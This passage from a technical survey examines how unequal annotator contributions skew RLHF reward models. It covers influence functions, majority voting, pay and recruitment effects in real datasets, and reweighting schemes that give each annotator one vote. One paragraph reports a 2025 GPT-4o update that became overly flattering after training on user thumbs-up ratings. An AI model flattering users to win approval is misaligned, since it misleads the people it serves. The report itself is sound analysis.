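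"Discounted" here means discounted relative to how much a person cares. Decisive people still move the model further than hesitant ones. A person's pull on the sum is $w_i$ times the length of $\theta_i$, and the formula gives these values when the features are independent with variance 1:

| Strength of preference (length of $\theta_i$) | Average slope $w_i$ | Pull ($w_i$ times length) |
|---|---|---|
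| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.365 |
| 8 | 0.049 | 0.389 |

Increasing preference strength from 1 to 8 cuts the weight by about three quarters but nearly doubles the pull. Aouad and colleagues write that the pull falls to zero for people with extremely strong preferences, who are then "ignored". That seems to be a mistake, because for normally distributed features the pull rises toward $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40. A pull that rises toward a limit is also consistent with a proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues that, with constant labeling shares, no finite amount of exaggeration is best for an annotator.

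Whether the discount is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A limit on each person's influence suits someone who thinks of annotators as voters, though hesitant annotators still have much less influence than the limit allows. It suits a utilitarian much less. In another of Aouad and colleagues' examples, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% strongly oppose it. If they oppose it by 10 units, the option's average utility is −2.3, but it still wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

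Comparisons alone do not show how strongly an annotator feels. The Bradley–Terry model estimates strength of preference from consistency, so a careful annotator with mild opinions can look the same as a careless one with strong opinions. An annotator may therefore gain influence just by reading the responses more attentively.

Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss so that it counts only whether the reward model orders each pair as the annotator did. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the ranking that the average implies. They tested it on 200 personas simulated by a language model, drawing users at random and having each judge five pairs. Ordinary pooling produced weights 63 degrees from the true average and disagreed with it on about 12% of pairs. Their method reduced these figures to 41 degrees and 8%. With 2,880 features to estimate,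 some of the error in both cases must be sampling noise, so the 63 degrees do not measure the discount alone.

### Comparisons in rarely covered directions

Statisticians use *influence functions* to estimate how much a fitted model depends on particular data points without fitting it again. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the formula for one person's answers to one query. Adding up a person's comparisons gives an approximation for the whole person:

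$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-i} \;\approx\; H^{-1} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \big(c_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}\big)\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad H = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat p_m\,(1-\hat p_m)\,\alpha_m\alpha_m^\top.$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the fit without annotator $i$, $c_{ij}$ is 1 if they chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the first response. Each term in the sum is the gradient of the log-likelihood for one comparison, which is large when the model gave the annotator's choice a low probability. The matrix $H$, the Hessian of the loss, measures how much evidence the whole dataset contains about each combination of features. Multiplying by its inverse divides each annotator's summed gradient by that amount of evidence, so a comparison has more influence when few others provide evidence about the same combination of features.

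In a set of 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 might be between answers that differ only in tone and 100 between answers that differ only in whether they carry a safety warning. Suppose opinion on both features is evenly divided. One annotator makes ten of the tone comparisons and always chooses the friendlier answer. Another makes ten of the warning comparisons and always chooses the one with the warning. Each has a gradient sum of $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. The entries of $H$ are $9{,}900/4 = 2{,}475$ for tone and $100/4 = 25$ for warnings, so the first annotator moves the reward for friendliness by 0.002 and the second moves the reward for warnings by 0.2, about a hundred times as far.

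An exact calculation gives nearly the same result. Without the second annotator, warnings win 40 of 90 comparisons instead of 50 of 100, and their reward falls by 0.22. The approximation gets worse as one person supplies a larger share of the comparisons along a direction. In the extreme case, one person is assigned a whole topic. If a single annotator had made all 100 warning comparisons, removing that annotator's data would leave no evidence about warnings. A penalty on large weights reduces this effect because it adds a constant to the diagonal of $H$, which limits how far a few comparisons can move a rarely covered feature.

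A few votes can matter a lot in real data too. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to public votes between two models' answers. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence functions to search for the most important votes and found that removing 2 out of 57,477 changed which model came first. In both votes, the second-place model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The top two models must have been nearly tied for two votes to change their order, and those votes were probably influential more because they were surprising than because they were rare. Still, the people who cast them affected the top of the ranking more than most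 people who voted equally often.

For a reward model built on a large language model, $H$ is far too big to invert. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, approximate the inverse and compress each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They score comparisons one at a time, but a developer who had kept annotator identities could add up each person's scores. Those totals would need careful interpretation, because the theory assumes a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks do not have. Min and colleagues also measure a comparison's influence by its effect on the model's performance on a validation set that the developer chooses, so an annotator with a sincere minority opinion could look as harmful as a careless one.

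### Majority labels for each item

The experiments in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) include a baseline reward model trained only on the majority's choice for each pair, using public datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that record several judgments per comparison. Xiao and colleagues analyze the method for one prompt with several responses. If $P(a \succ b)$ is the fraction of judgments that favor $a$ over $b$, the objective becomes

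$$\sum_{a \neq b} \mathbf{1}\big[P(a \succ b) > \tfrac12\big]\, \log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They prove that the fitted rewards then rank responses by how many rivals each one defeats by majority, which is a voting method called the *Copeland rule*. Unlike ordinary pooling, it always puts a Condorcet winner first. Their proof assumes that every voter has ranked every response.

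Under majority voting, each judge has one vote per item, and each item counts once in training whether three people judged it or seven. Pooling would give the item with seven judges more than twice the weight of the item with three. But if each judge makes one comparison on the item, pooling already treats those judges equally, and the majority vote changes the margin. Suppose the same five people judge every pair and always divide three to two. Pooling gives a modest difference in reward of 0.41. Majority voting treats every pair as a unanimous win, so the two people in the minority no longer affect the result.

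Majority voting can make annotators' influence less equal across items. Suppose nine annotators work in three fixed panels of three, and each panel judges 100 items, so everyone casts 100 votes. Four annotators always prefer blunt answers and five always prefer gentle ones. The first two panels each have two annotators who prefer blunt answers, and the third has none. If all 900 votes are pooled, the blunt answer gets 44% of them and a reward of −0.22, so the gentle answer wins. With majority voting, the blunt answer wins on two of the three panels, which gives it 200 of the 300 training labels and a reward of +0.69. The three counties example has the same problem. Drawing a new panel at random for each item largely removes it, since blunt answers would then win about 40% of the labels.

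Panel size also affects influence. An annotator who judges 100 items alone decides all 100 training labels, but one who sits on 100 panels of seven decides only the labels on which the other six are tied. Such ties occur about 31 times if the other six choose at random, and once or twice if each of them has a 90% chance of picking the same response.

Majority voting also leaves people who sit on more panels with more votes. Inverse-count weighting, which divides each person's weight by the number of comparisons they supplied, cannot correct this afterward, because each majority label combines several people's votes. A developer would have to keep the individual votes and apply the weights before counting them.

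## How recruitment, pay and quotas decide who supplies most of the data

How many comparisons each person supplies depends on who takes the work, how the developer pays for it and whether any rule limits how many one person can do. Developers usually choose these arrangements for speed, cost or quality, but under a pooled likelihood the arrangements also determine each person's weight.

### Measuring concentration

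The simplest measure of concentration is the *top-k share*, the fraction of all comparisons that the $k$ most active annotators supplied. In the six-annotator example, where one person made 600 comparisons and five others made 80 each, the top-1 share is 60%. The measure does not show how the remaining work is divided.

The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes, compares every pair of people. If annotator $i$ supplied $m_i$ comparisons, it is

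$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |m_i - m_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i}.$$

The Gini coefficient equals 0 when everyone supplied the same number of comparisons and approaches 1 when one person out of many supplied nearly all of them. For the six annotators, it is 0.43. It does not depend on the number of annotators, so an even split gives 0 whether there are two or two thousand.

For questions about influence, the most useful measure is probably the *effective number of annotators*, which is one divided by the sum of squared labeling shares:

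$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}.$$

If everyone supplies the same share of the data, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of people. For the six annotators it is $1/(0.60^2 + 5 \times 0.08^2)$, or about 2.6, so their data are as concentrated as if 2.6 equally active people had supplied them. If the developer then recruits 94 more people who make one comparison each, the headcount rises to 100, but $n_{\text{eff}}$ rises only to 3.1 and the Gini coefficient doubles to 0.88. A few annotators can therefore have most of the influence even when the headcount is large.

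None of these measures shows whether the busiest annotators hold unusual opinions. For a single pair of responses, let $\hat p$ be the pooled win share and $\bar p$ the average when each person counts once. Some algebra gives

$$\hat p - \bar p = \rho\,\sigma_p\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}} - 1},$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' own win shares and $\rho$ is the correlation between those win shares and the number of comparisons each person made. (The left side is the covariance of the two divided by the average count, and the square root is the standard deviation of the counts divided by their average.) In the example $\rho$ is 1, $\sigma_p$ is 0.30 and the square root is 1.16. Their product is 0.35, which is the gap between the pooled share of 0.58 and the equal-weight share of 0.23.

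The gap disappears if all annotators agree, if they all supply the same number of comparisons, or if the number they supply is unrelated to their opinions. When a few people supply most of the comparisons, researchers usually hope that the third condition holds. This is reasonable in a large pool, but among six people two unrelated quantities will often have a correlation of 0.4 or more by chance.

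### Pay by the task and pay by the hour

Anthropic's early data collection shows how much pay can affect the weights. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they started with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. To draw up a list of people to keep working with, they evaluated only these prolific workers, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were.

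The researchers also recruited on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and ended up with about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from MTurk. They paid the Upwork workers by the hour and the MTurk workers by the task. In a typical week, the MTurk half supplied 80–85% of the select workers' comparisons. Bai and colleagues explain that MTurk workers tended to take on more work and that per-task pay encouraged quicker conversations.

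The two groups were about the same size, so an average MTurk worker supplied 4 to 5.7 times as many comparisons as an average Upwork worker. Even if everyone within each group had supplied the same number, the effective number of annotators would have been 20 to 22 instead of 30. The real number was presumably lower, but the paper gives no counts for individuals.

These differences carried over into training because the researchers gave every comparison in the dataset equal weight. They also discarded comparisons in which the worker had chosen the weakest strength of preference. If two workers did the same amount of work, the one who chose stronger preferences more often would have had more comparisons in the dataset, and so more influence.

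A larger group of general MTurk workers mostly did "red-team" tasks, in which they tried to provoke harmful responses. So the select workers probably had most of the influence over what the model learned about helpfulness. In Anthropic's survey, none of the 28 select workers who responded was 55 or older, compared with 18 of the 115 general workers.

The survey results are not broken down by platform, so it is unknown whether MTurk and Upwork workers wanted different things from a chatbot. They may have differed on length, because someone paid by the task gains from reading quickly and may come to prefer short answers. If so, the reward model would have learned how long answers should be mostly from people with a financial reason to want them short.

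### Concentration in crowd work and volunteer projects

Anthropic's figures are typical of crowd work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied three large collections of image annotations from MTurk. The most active 20% of workers in each collection wrote 91.8% of the image descriptions, wrote 90.9% of the questions and answers about images, and did 88.9% of the checking of other people's questions and answers. For the image descriptions, the top 1%, some 27 people, averaged 5,455 tasks each and did about a quarter of the total. If the top 20% do 90% of the work, the effective number of workers is at most a quarter of the headcount.

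Hata and colleagues surveyed long-term workers, who had completed at least 100 tasks, and found that they were older and more often female than MTurk workers in general. Anthropic's select workers were younger than its general workers. The most active annotators can evidently be older or younger than the rest, so a developer would have to check each project.

There are still good reasons to rely on prolific workers. The same study found that they kept up their quality over months, and that accuracy on a worker's first five tasks predicted accuracy on their last ten with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. In an experiment that varied the accuracy required for acceptance, workers below a strict threshold tended to leave rather than improve. This is convenient quality control for image labels, but if a developer accepted preference data only from people who usually agreed with the majority,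 it might drive out annotators with sincere minority opinions.

Unpaid projects have similar problems. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write conversations and rank the replies. It rewarded people for doing more by awarding points for completed tasks and publishing leaderboards. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and warn that it likely over-represents those users' values and interests.

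When several OpenAssistant volunteers ranked the same replies, the project merged their rankings with a voting method, which limited one person's influence on any single ranking. But volunteers also wrote the replies whose rankings were used to train the project's reward models, so a very active volunteer could influence both the replies and their rankings.

### Collections designed around people

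Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) began PRISM, the dataset that supplied the example about the South African president, by deciding whom to hear from. As *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes, they recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a platform for research studies, and paid them £9 an hour. To keep countries with many active workers from dominating the sample, they ran 33 separate country studies with their own quotas, alongside samples for Britain and the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

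Each participant was asked to have six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. When each person does a fixed amount of work, a quota on people also roughly sets how much data each group supplies. The participants held 8,011 conversations, an average of 5.3 each rather than six, because some did not follow the instructions exactly or had technical problems.

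Kirk and colleagues therefore also released a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each of the three conversation types. But the average is about 5.4 conversations per person, so some participants must have contributed fewer than six, and the subset does not give everyone exactly the same weight.

Even if every participant had completed six conversations, they would have supplied unequal numbers of comparisons. Participants usually rated four responses to their opening prompt and two at each later turn, and a conversation could last from 2 to 10 turns. Splitting the ratings into pairs gives six comparisons for the first turn and one for each later turn. Ignoring ties, six two-turn conversations therefore yield 42 pairs and six ten-turn conversations yield 90, so the participant with the longer conversations would have about twice the weight in a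 pooled likelihood.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has much more data per person than PRISM. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected 233,319 comparisons in 2025 from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. An outside vendor paid the annotators between \$28 and \$90 an hour, depending on country and education. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM.

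The most active annotator completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median. Each conversation had two to four turns with one choice per turn, so this person made at most about 1,000 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset. The average number of comparisons per annotator, about 65, is also close to the median. If a few people had done most of the work, the average would be much higher than the median. The annotators' weights are unequal, but nobody supplied a share close to the prolific annotator's 60% in the six-person example.

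Zhang and colleagues also had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. In PRISM and Anthropic's data, only one person judged each prompt.

### Floors, caps and quotas

A developer can limit concentration during collection by setting a minimum number of comparisons per person (a *floor*) or a maximum (a *cap*). The table shows each applied to the six annotators, assuming everyone complies and keeps the same opinions.

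| Rule | Prolific annotator's comparisons | Each other annotator's comparisons | Effective number | Pooled share of the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 80 | 2.6 | 0.58 |
| Floor of 200 | 600 | 200 | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| Cap of 100 | 100 | 80 | 5.95 | 0.26 |

Either rule alone makes the gentle answer win. The cap comes closer to the equal-weight share of 0.23 but halves the amount of data unless the developer recruits more people.

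A cap guarantees a minimum level of diversity whatever people do. If nobody may supply more than $b$ of the $M$ comparisons, no labeling share exceeds $b/M$, and the effective number is at least $M/b$. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons with a cap of 100 has an effective number of at least 100. A floor gives no such guarantee, because it leaves the most active person free to do as much as they like. Together, a floor of $a$ and a cap of $b$ limit the ratio between any two people's weights to $b/a$, and they guarantee that

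$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \;\geq\; \frac{4ab}{(a+b)^2}.$$

If each annotator supplies at least 50 and at most 100 comparisons, the effective number of annotators is at least 89% of the headcount. This follows because $(m_i - a)(b - m_i)$ cannot be negative, where $m_i$ is annotator $i$'s count, $a$ is the floor and $b$ is the cap. That limits the average squared count for a given average count.

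A floor can also change who is in the dataset, because a developer cannot force people to continue and often enforces the floor by excluding those who stop early. Zhang and colleagues offer demographically balanced subsets of Community Alignment with 2,215 people in all, and a second version with 1,850 people that includes only annotators with at least ten conversations. The second is more useful for studying individuals, but it leaves out anyone who found the task too tedious or difficult to do ten times. Caps apply to accounts rather than people, so someone with two accounts can supply twice as much.

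A demographic *quota* sets how many people of each kind take part. It does not control how much each of them does. If group $g$ makes up a fraction $q_g$ of the annotators and its members average $\bar m_g$ comparisons, the group's share of the data is

$$\frac{q_g\,\bar m_g}{\sum_h q_h\,\bar m_h}.$$

Suppose the prolific annotator in the example belongs to an age group that makes up one-sixth of the population, and the other five annotators belong to other age groups. The panel then has the same share of this age group as the population, but the group supplies 60% of the comparisons. Similarly, if half the annotators are women and half are men, but the men make three times as many comparisons on average, women supply a quarter of the data.

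Even a quota on people is hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues gave their vendor target distributions for age, gender, ethnicity and education. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups completed annotations at lower rates than others. Many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, which often led to late or incomplete work. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The researchers ran a second wave of collection aimed at the missing groups and then selected balanced subsets. The subset for India kept 775 of 1,192 people and reduced the share of men to 54%.

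The published breakdowns of these subsets count annotators but don't give any group's share of the comparisons. If older people both joined less often and did less work once they had joined, balancing the number of annotators would correct only the first problem. In this case anyone can check, because the released data are broken down by annotator. A developer with such records can correct the shares afterward by removing some of the busiest annotators' comparisons or giving more weight to comparisons from underrepresented groups.

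### Feedback from product users

Many chatbots also collect preferences from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses to a query and asks which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that developers have little control over label quality because users have no obligation to choose carefully.

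Users also decide how much feedback they give, and those who use a product most have the most opportunities to give it. Suppose a chatbot asks for a comparison after one in every hundred responses. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day will get about 180 requests a year, and someone who sends five a week will get two or three. If both always answer, the first has about 70 times the weight of the second. But many people ignore such requests, so the weights also depend on who likes giving feedback.

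Cai and Li propose a way to find careless users. The developer generates the two responses with two models, one known to be better, and estimates each user's attentiveness from how often they prefer the better model's response. The developer then trains only on labels from attentive users. This may well improve the data, but it does not equalize how much each user contributes, because an attentive user with 500 labels still contributes 500. The developer could also mistake a user with unusual tastes for a careless one.

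The best-known case of user feedback affecting a model is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable responses.

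OpenAI did not say how the ratings were distributed among users, so the episode is weak evidence about concentration. Weighting users equally would have helped if heavy users were especially fond of flattery. But if most people give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises them, equal weighting would have produced much the same model.

This lack of detail is normal. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that collecting preference data is among the most opaque parts of the process. He says that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One reason may be that developers often buy the data from specialized companies, whose standard contracts often forbid publishing it. He adds that companies may train on preferences collected in their products or use them only for evaluation,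 depending on the application.

The public version of Anthropic's dataset does not identify annotators, and Zhang and colleagues list its median number of conversations per person as unknown. Outside researchers therefore cannot test whether its busiest annotators had different preferences from the rest, or calculate its effective number of annotators, let alone the number for most commercial models.

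### How the choice of people changes the result

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much it matters who gives the feedback. They repeatedly drew a small group of participants and let it choose one of 21 language models for everybody, based on average rating. Four versions drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative national sample. Three others drew 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. The researchers then measured how well the chosen model suited the whole sample and the people outside the favored group, using its average rating and how often participants would pick it from the responses to an opening prompt.

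Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that was worse for the population. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also chose worse models for the population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but those choices left non-white people worse off, which an average over everyone would not show.

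No choice of group could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of giving the response to an opening prompt that a participant liked best.

The experiment varied who was in the group, not how many comparisons each member supplied, so its relevance to unequal counts is indirect. A dataset with 100 annotators and an effective number of 10 has roughly the sampling noise of a group of 10, so a developer who relies on a few prolific people runs a similar risk of getting an unrepresentative sample. If the prolific people are mostly from one group, the experiments with men and white participants are a closer parallel. But choosing among 21 finished models is a much coarser decision than fitting a reward model, so the effects may differ in size.

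*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the influence of very active people on Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write notes that add context to posts and others rate how helpful the notes are. The study analyzed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between 2021 and 2025. About 20% of the raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and the Gini coefficient was 0.78. The coefficient for individual years rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and then stayed close to 0.8, so the concentration persisted beyond the system's early days.

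The most active raters also behaved differently. The researchers scored each rater from −1 to 1 according to which party's posts the rater tended to defend, using posts by accounts with a known party affiliation. The scores formed two overlapping clusters among less active raters, but the clusters were much further apart among the most active tenth, with a shift toward the Republican side. Noise may explain some of the difference in separation, because a score based on 30 ratings is noisier than one based on thousands and noise blurs the clusters together, but the shift toward one party is harder to explain that way.

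Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters. Removing 10 people hid 4,587 of 152,565 publicly visible notes, about 3%. Removing 10,000 people, about 0.8% of all raters (the paper misprints this as roughly 0.007%), changed the results much more. Of the notes rated unhelpful in either the original run or this one, only 69% were rated unhelpful in both.

These removals also deleted many ratings. The study does not compare them with deleting the same number of ratings at random, so some of the changes may come from having less data rather than from whose ratings were removed.

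The Community Notes algorithm also works quite differently from a reward model. It publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in the past both find it helpful, so like-minded raters cannot get a note published by volume alone. A pooled likelihood has no such requirement, and a thousand extra comparisons from people who all agree count in full. However, Community Notes turns its scores into yes-or-no decisions, so a small change can make a note appear or disappear, whereas a reward model's scores would move only slightly. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence about RLHF. The finding that the busiest volunteers had more partisan rating patterns is more relevant, because it is evidence that activity and opinion can be correlated, and unequal counts distort a pooled average when they are.

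## Reweighting schemes that give each annotator one vote

When a few annotators supplied most of a dataset, a developer can correct for the imbalance without collecting new data, provided the records show who made each comparison. The developer can weight each comparison differently in training, discard some comparisons, or model each annotator separately and combine the models. These methods are all meant to give each annotator one vote, but they differ in what counts as a vote when annotators have answered different questions.

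### Dividing each person's weight by their count

*Inverse-count weighting* multiplies every comparison by one over the number its annotator supplied. The training objective becomes

$$\ell_{\text{eq}}(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma\big(r(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^+) - r(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^-)\big).$$

The factor $1/m_i$ is the only change from the pooled likelihood, and it makes each person's weights sum to one. Developers who use DPO can put the same factor in front of its terms. On a single pair of responses, the fitted share of A is now the plain average of the annotators' own win shares:

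$$\hat p_{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

In the six-annotator example, each of the prolific annotator's 600 comparisons gets a weight of 1/600, and each of the other 400 gets 1/80. The blunt answer, A, gets 540/600 = 0.9 from the prolific annotator and 8/80 = 0.1 from each of the other five annotators, for a total of 1.4 out of 6. Its share falls from 0.58 to 0.23 and its reward advantage from +0.32 to −1.19, so the gentle answer now ranks first.

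This also passes May's test. If the prolific annotator swaps preferences with one of the others, the prolific annotator contributes 0.1 and the other contributes 0.9, and the total is still 1.4.

Training code can easily cancel the weights by accident. Reward models train on small batches of comparisons, and some code divides each batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch. With one comparison per batch, the weight cancels and the loss is the pooled likelihood again; with a few per batch, the weights partly cancel. Dividing by a constant avoids this, and multiplying all the weights by $M/n$ keeps their average at one, so the usual learning rate and penalties still work.

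Developers must also decide whether to count pairs or turns. A PRISM participant with six two-turn conversations supplies 42 pairs, 36 of them from the opening turns, where there were four responses to rate. Inverse-count weighting would leave 86% of that person's vote on opening turns. The developer could spread the vote evenly over turns by first giving each turn a total weight of one and then dividing by the number of turns.

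Even when annotators have equal weight in the likelihood, those who choose more decisively still influence the fitted rewards more than those who hesitate.

### Drawing a person first

*Balanced sampling* leaves the loss alone and changes the order in which the training program picks its examples. At each step it draws an annotator, with equal probability for everyone, and then draws one of that person's comparisons. Any particular comparison by annotator $i$ comes up with probability $\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{m_i}$, so the expected log-likelihood at each step is

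$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \frac{1}{n\,m_i}\, \log \sigma\big(r(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^+) - r(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^-)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\,\ell_{\text{eq}}(r).$$

Dividing by $n$ does not change which reward function is best, so balanced sampling and inverse-count weighting have the same optimal reward model and satisfy anonymity in the same cases.

In practice, sampling and inverse-count weighting can behave differently because sampling repeats some comparisons and skips others. In 1,000 draws from the six annotators, each person comes up about 167 times. The less active annotators' comparisons each appear about twice, while only a quarter of the prolific annotator's appear at all. With 100 annotators and 10,000 draws, a comparison from someone who made only one would be used about 100 times. A large model can memorize an example repeated that often, and OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT overfitted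 with far less repetition. Inverse-count weighting relies just as heavily on that one comparison by giving it a very large weight. A developer can exclude people with only a few comparisons, but equal weighting was meant to help those people.

### Capping after collection

A developer can also keep at most $b$ comparisons from each person, chosen at random, and train on those as usual. This requires no change to the training code. With a cap of 80, each of the six annotators contributes 80 comparisons, and the blunt answer wins an average of 112 out of 480, again a share of 0.23.

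Capping lowers the busiest people's weight but does not raise anyone else's. Someone who made eight comparisons would still have a tenth of the weight of someone at the cap. Exact equality requires a cap no higher than the smallest count, which could mean discarding nearly all the comparisons, so most caps will sacrifice some equality for precision. In the example, a cap of 100 still violates anonymity slightly. If the prolific annotator exchanges preferences with one of the others, the blunt answer's share falls from 0.26 to 0.23, compared with a fall from 0.58 to 0.16 in the pooled share.

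The comparisons to keep should be chosen at random, since someone's first 80 may come from different topics than the rest. But a single random cut adds noise. A's wins among the prolific annotator's 80 surviving comparisons would typically differ from 72 by two or three. A developer can avoid that noise by keeping all the data and weighting each comparison by $\min(1, b/m_i)$. Each person's total weight is then $\min(m_i, b)$, the same as under the cap.

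### Equal votes within each prompt or topic

None of these methods controls how a person's vote is divided among topics. Suppose one annotator made 100 comparisons of medical answers, and another made 10 of medical answers and 90 of poems. Because their totals are equal, inverse-count weighting gives all 200 comparisons the same weight, and the first annotator has ten times as much weight on medicine as the second.

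The developer can normalize within topics instead. Let $m_{it}$ be the number of comparisons that annotator $i$ made on topic $t$, let $n_t$ be the number of people who judged that topic, and let $v_t$ be the importance of the topic, such as its share of real use. The objective is

$$\sum_{t} \frac{v_t}{n_t} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{topic } t} \frac{1}{m_{it}} \sum_{j=1}^{m_{it}} \log \sigma\big(r(x_{itj}, y_{itj}^+) - r(x_{itj}, y_{itj}^-)\big).$$

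The two annotators now have equal weight on medicine, but the second has additional weight on poems, so their totals are no longer equal.

Topic normalization can make annotators' weights less equal. In an earlier example, one annotator who liked blunt answers made all the medical comparisons, and five who liked gentle ones made all the poetry comparisons. Each supplied 100 comparisons, so inverse-count weighting gave each person a sixth of the total weight. If the two topics have equal weight, topic normalization gives the medical annotator half the total and each of the others a tenth. A reward model with a single value for bluntness would then learn a value of 0 instead of −1.19.

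Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, apply a version of this to single items and call it Random Select. They classify posts and dialogues as offensive or not, rather than comparing responses. For each item, they draw one of its annotators with equal probability and train on that person's label. On average, this gives everyone who judged the item equal weight on it, and it does not require knowing who they were, as long as nobody judged the same item twice. But someone who labeled 1,000 items is entered in 1,000 draws, so labeling more items still gives a person more total weight. Where each prompt has only one annotator, as in PRISM and Anthropic's data, people's weights stay proportional to the number of prompts they judged.

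#### Why no set of weights is enough

The formula for exchanging preferences on one pair extends to many queries. Let $s_{iz}$ be annotator $i$'s share of the total weight on query $z$, and $p_{iz}$ the frequency with which that person would choose the first response. A flexible reward model fits the average $\sum_i s_{iz}\,p_{iz}$. If annotators $i$ and $j$ exchange preferences but keep their own queries and weights, this average changes by

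$$(s_{iz} - s_{jz})(p_{jz} - p_{iz}).$$

For the result to stay the same whatever the two people prefer, they must have equal shares on every query. Anyone who did not judge a query has a share of zero on it, so full anonymity requires every annotator to judge every query used in training. No large preference dataset comes close to meeting this requirement. In the medical example, a model that learns each topic separately gives bluntness a reward of +2.20 on medical questions under any weights, because the data contain nobody else's opinion on those questions.

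Random assignment of prompts gives a weaker guarantee. Each annotator has the same chance of receiving any given prompt, so inverse-count weighting treats annotators equally on average across possible assignments, but not within the actual assignment.

### One model per person

Some researchers fit a separate preference model to each annotator and then combine the models, counting each one once. An annotator who makes more comparisons gets a more accurate model but no extra weight. Because a model can predict choices its annotator never made, every annotator can be represented on every query. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person and needs enough from each person to fit a model. An early example is *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), which trained a scoring function for each annotator and combined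 the functions as in a Borda count, by adding up the scores they gave each object.

#### Virtual democracy

A *virtual democracy* uses the fitted models to cast votes on people's behalf. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built one for a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident and must choose whom to endanger. They used 18.3 million comparisons that 1.3 million visitors made on the Moral Machine website. Their method fits a model to each voter, based on features such as the number and ages of the victims, and combines these models into one summary model. When a dilemma arises, it uses the summary model to work out how voters would rank the available options, then applies a voting rule.

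They call the resulting profile "anonymous", which here has nearly May's meaning, because the profile records what fraction of voters hold each ranking. They also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters at this stage. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining support will pick the option with the highest typical utility in the summary model, or include it in a tie. Borda count and the Copeland rule both qualify. The compromise between people therefore happens earlier, when the individual models are combined into one.

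*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes averaging voters' fitted parameters as a common way to combine their models. For the six annotators, the fitted reward advantages of the blunt answer are +2.20 for the prolific annotator and −2.20 for each of the others, which average −1.46. If the prolific annotator had chosen A all 600 times, their best-fitting advantage would be infinite, and so would the average. A penalty on large rewards keeps the average finite, but a very consistent annotator can still outweigh several others, even though each has one model.

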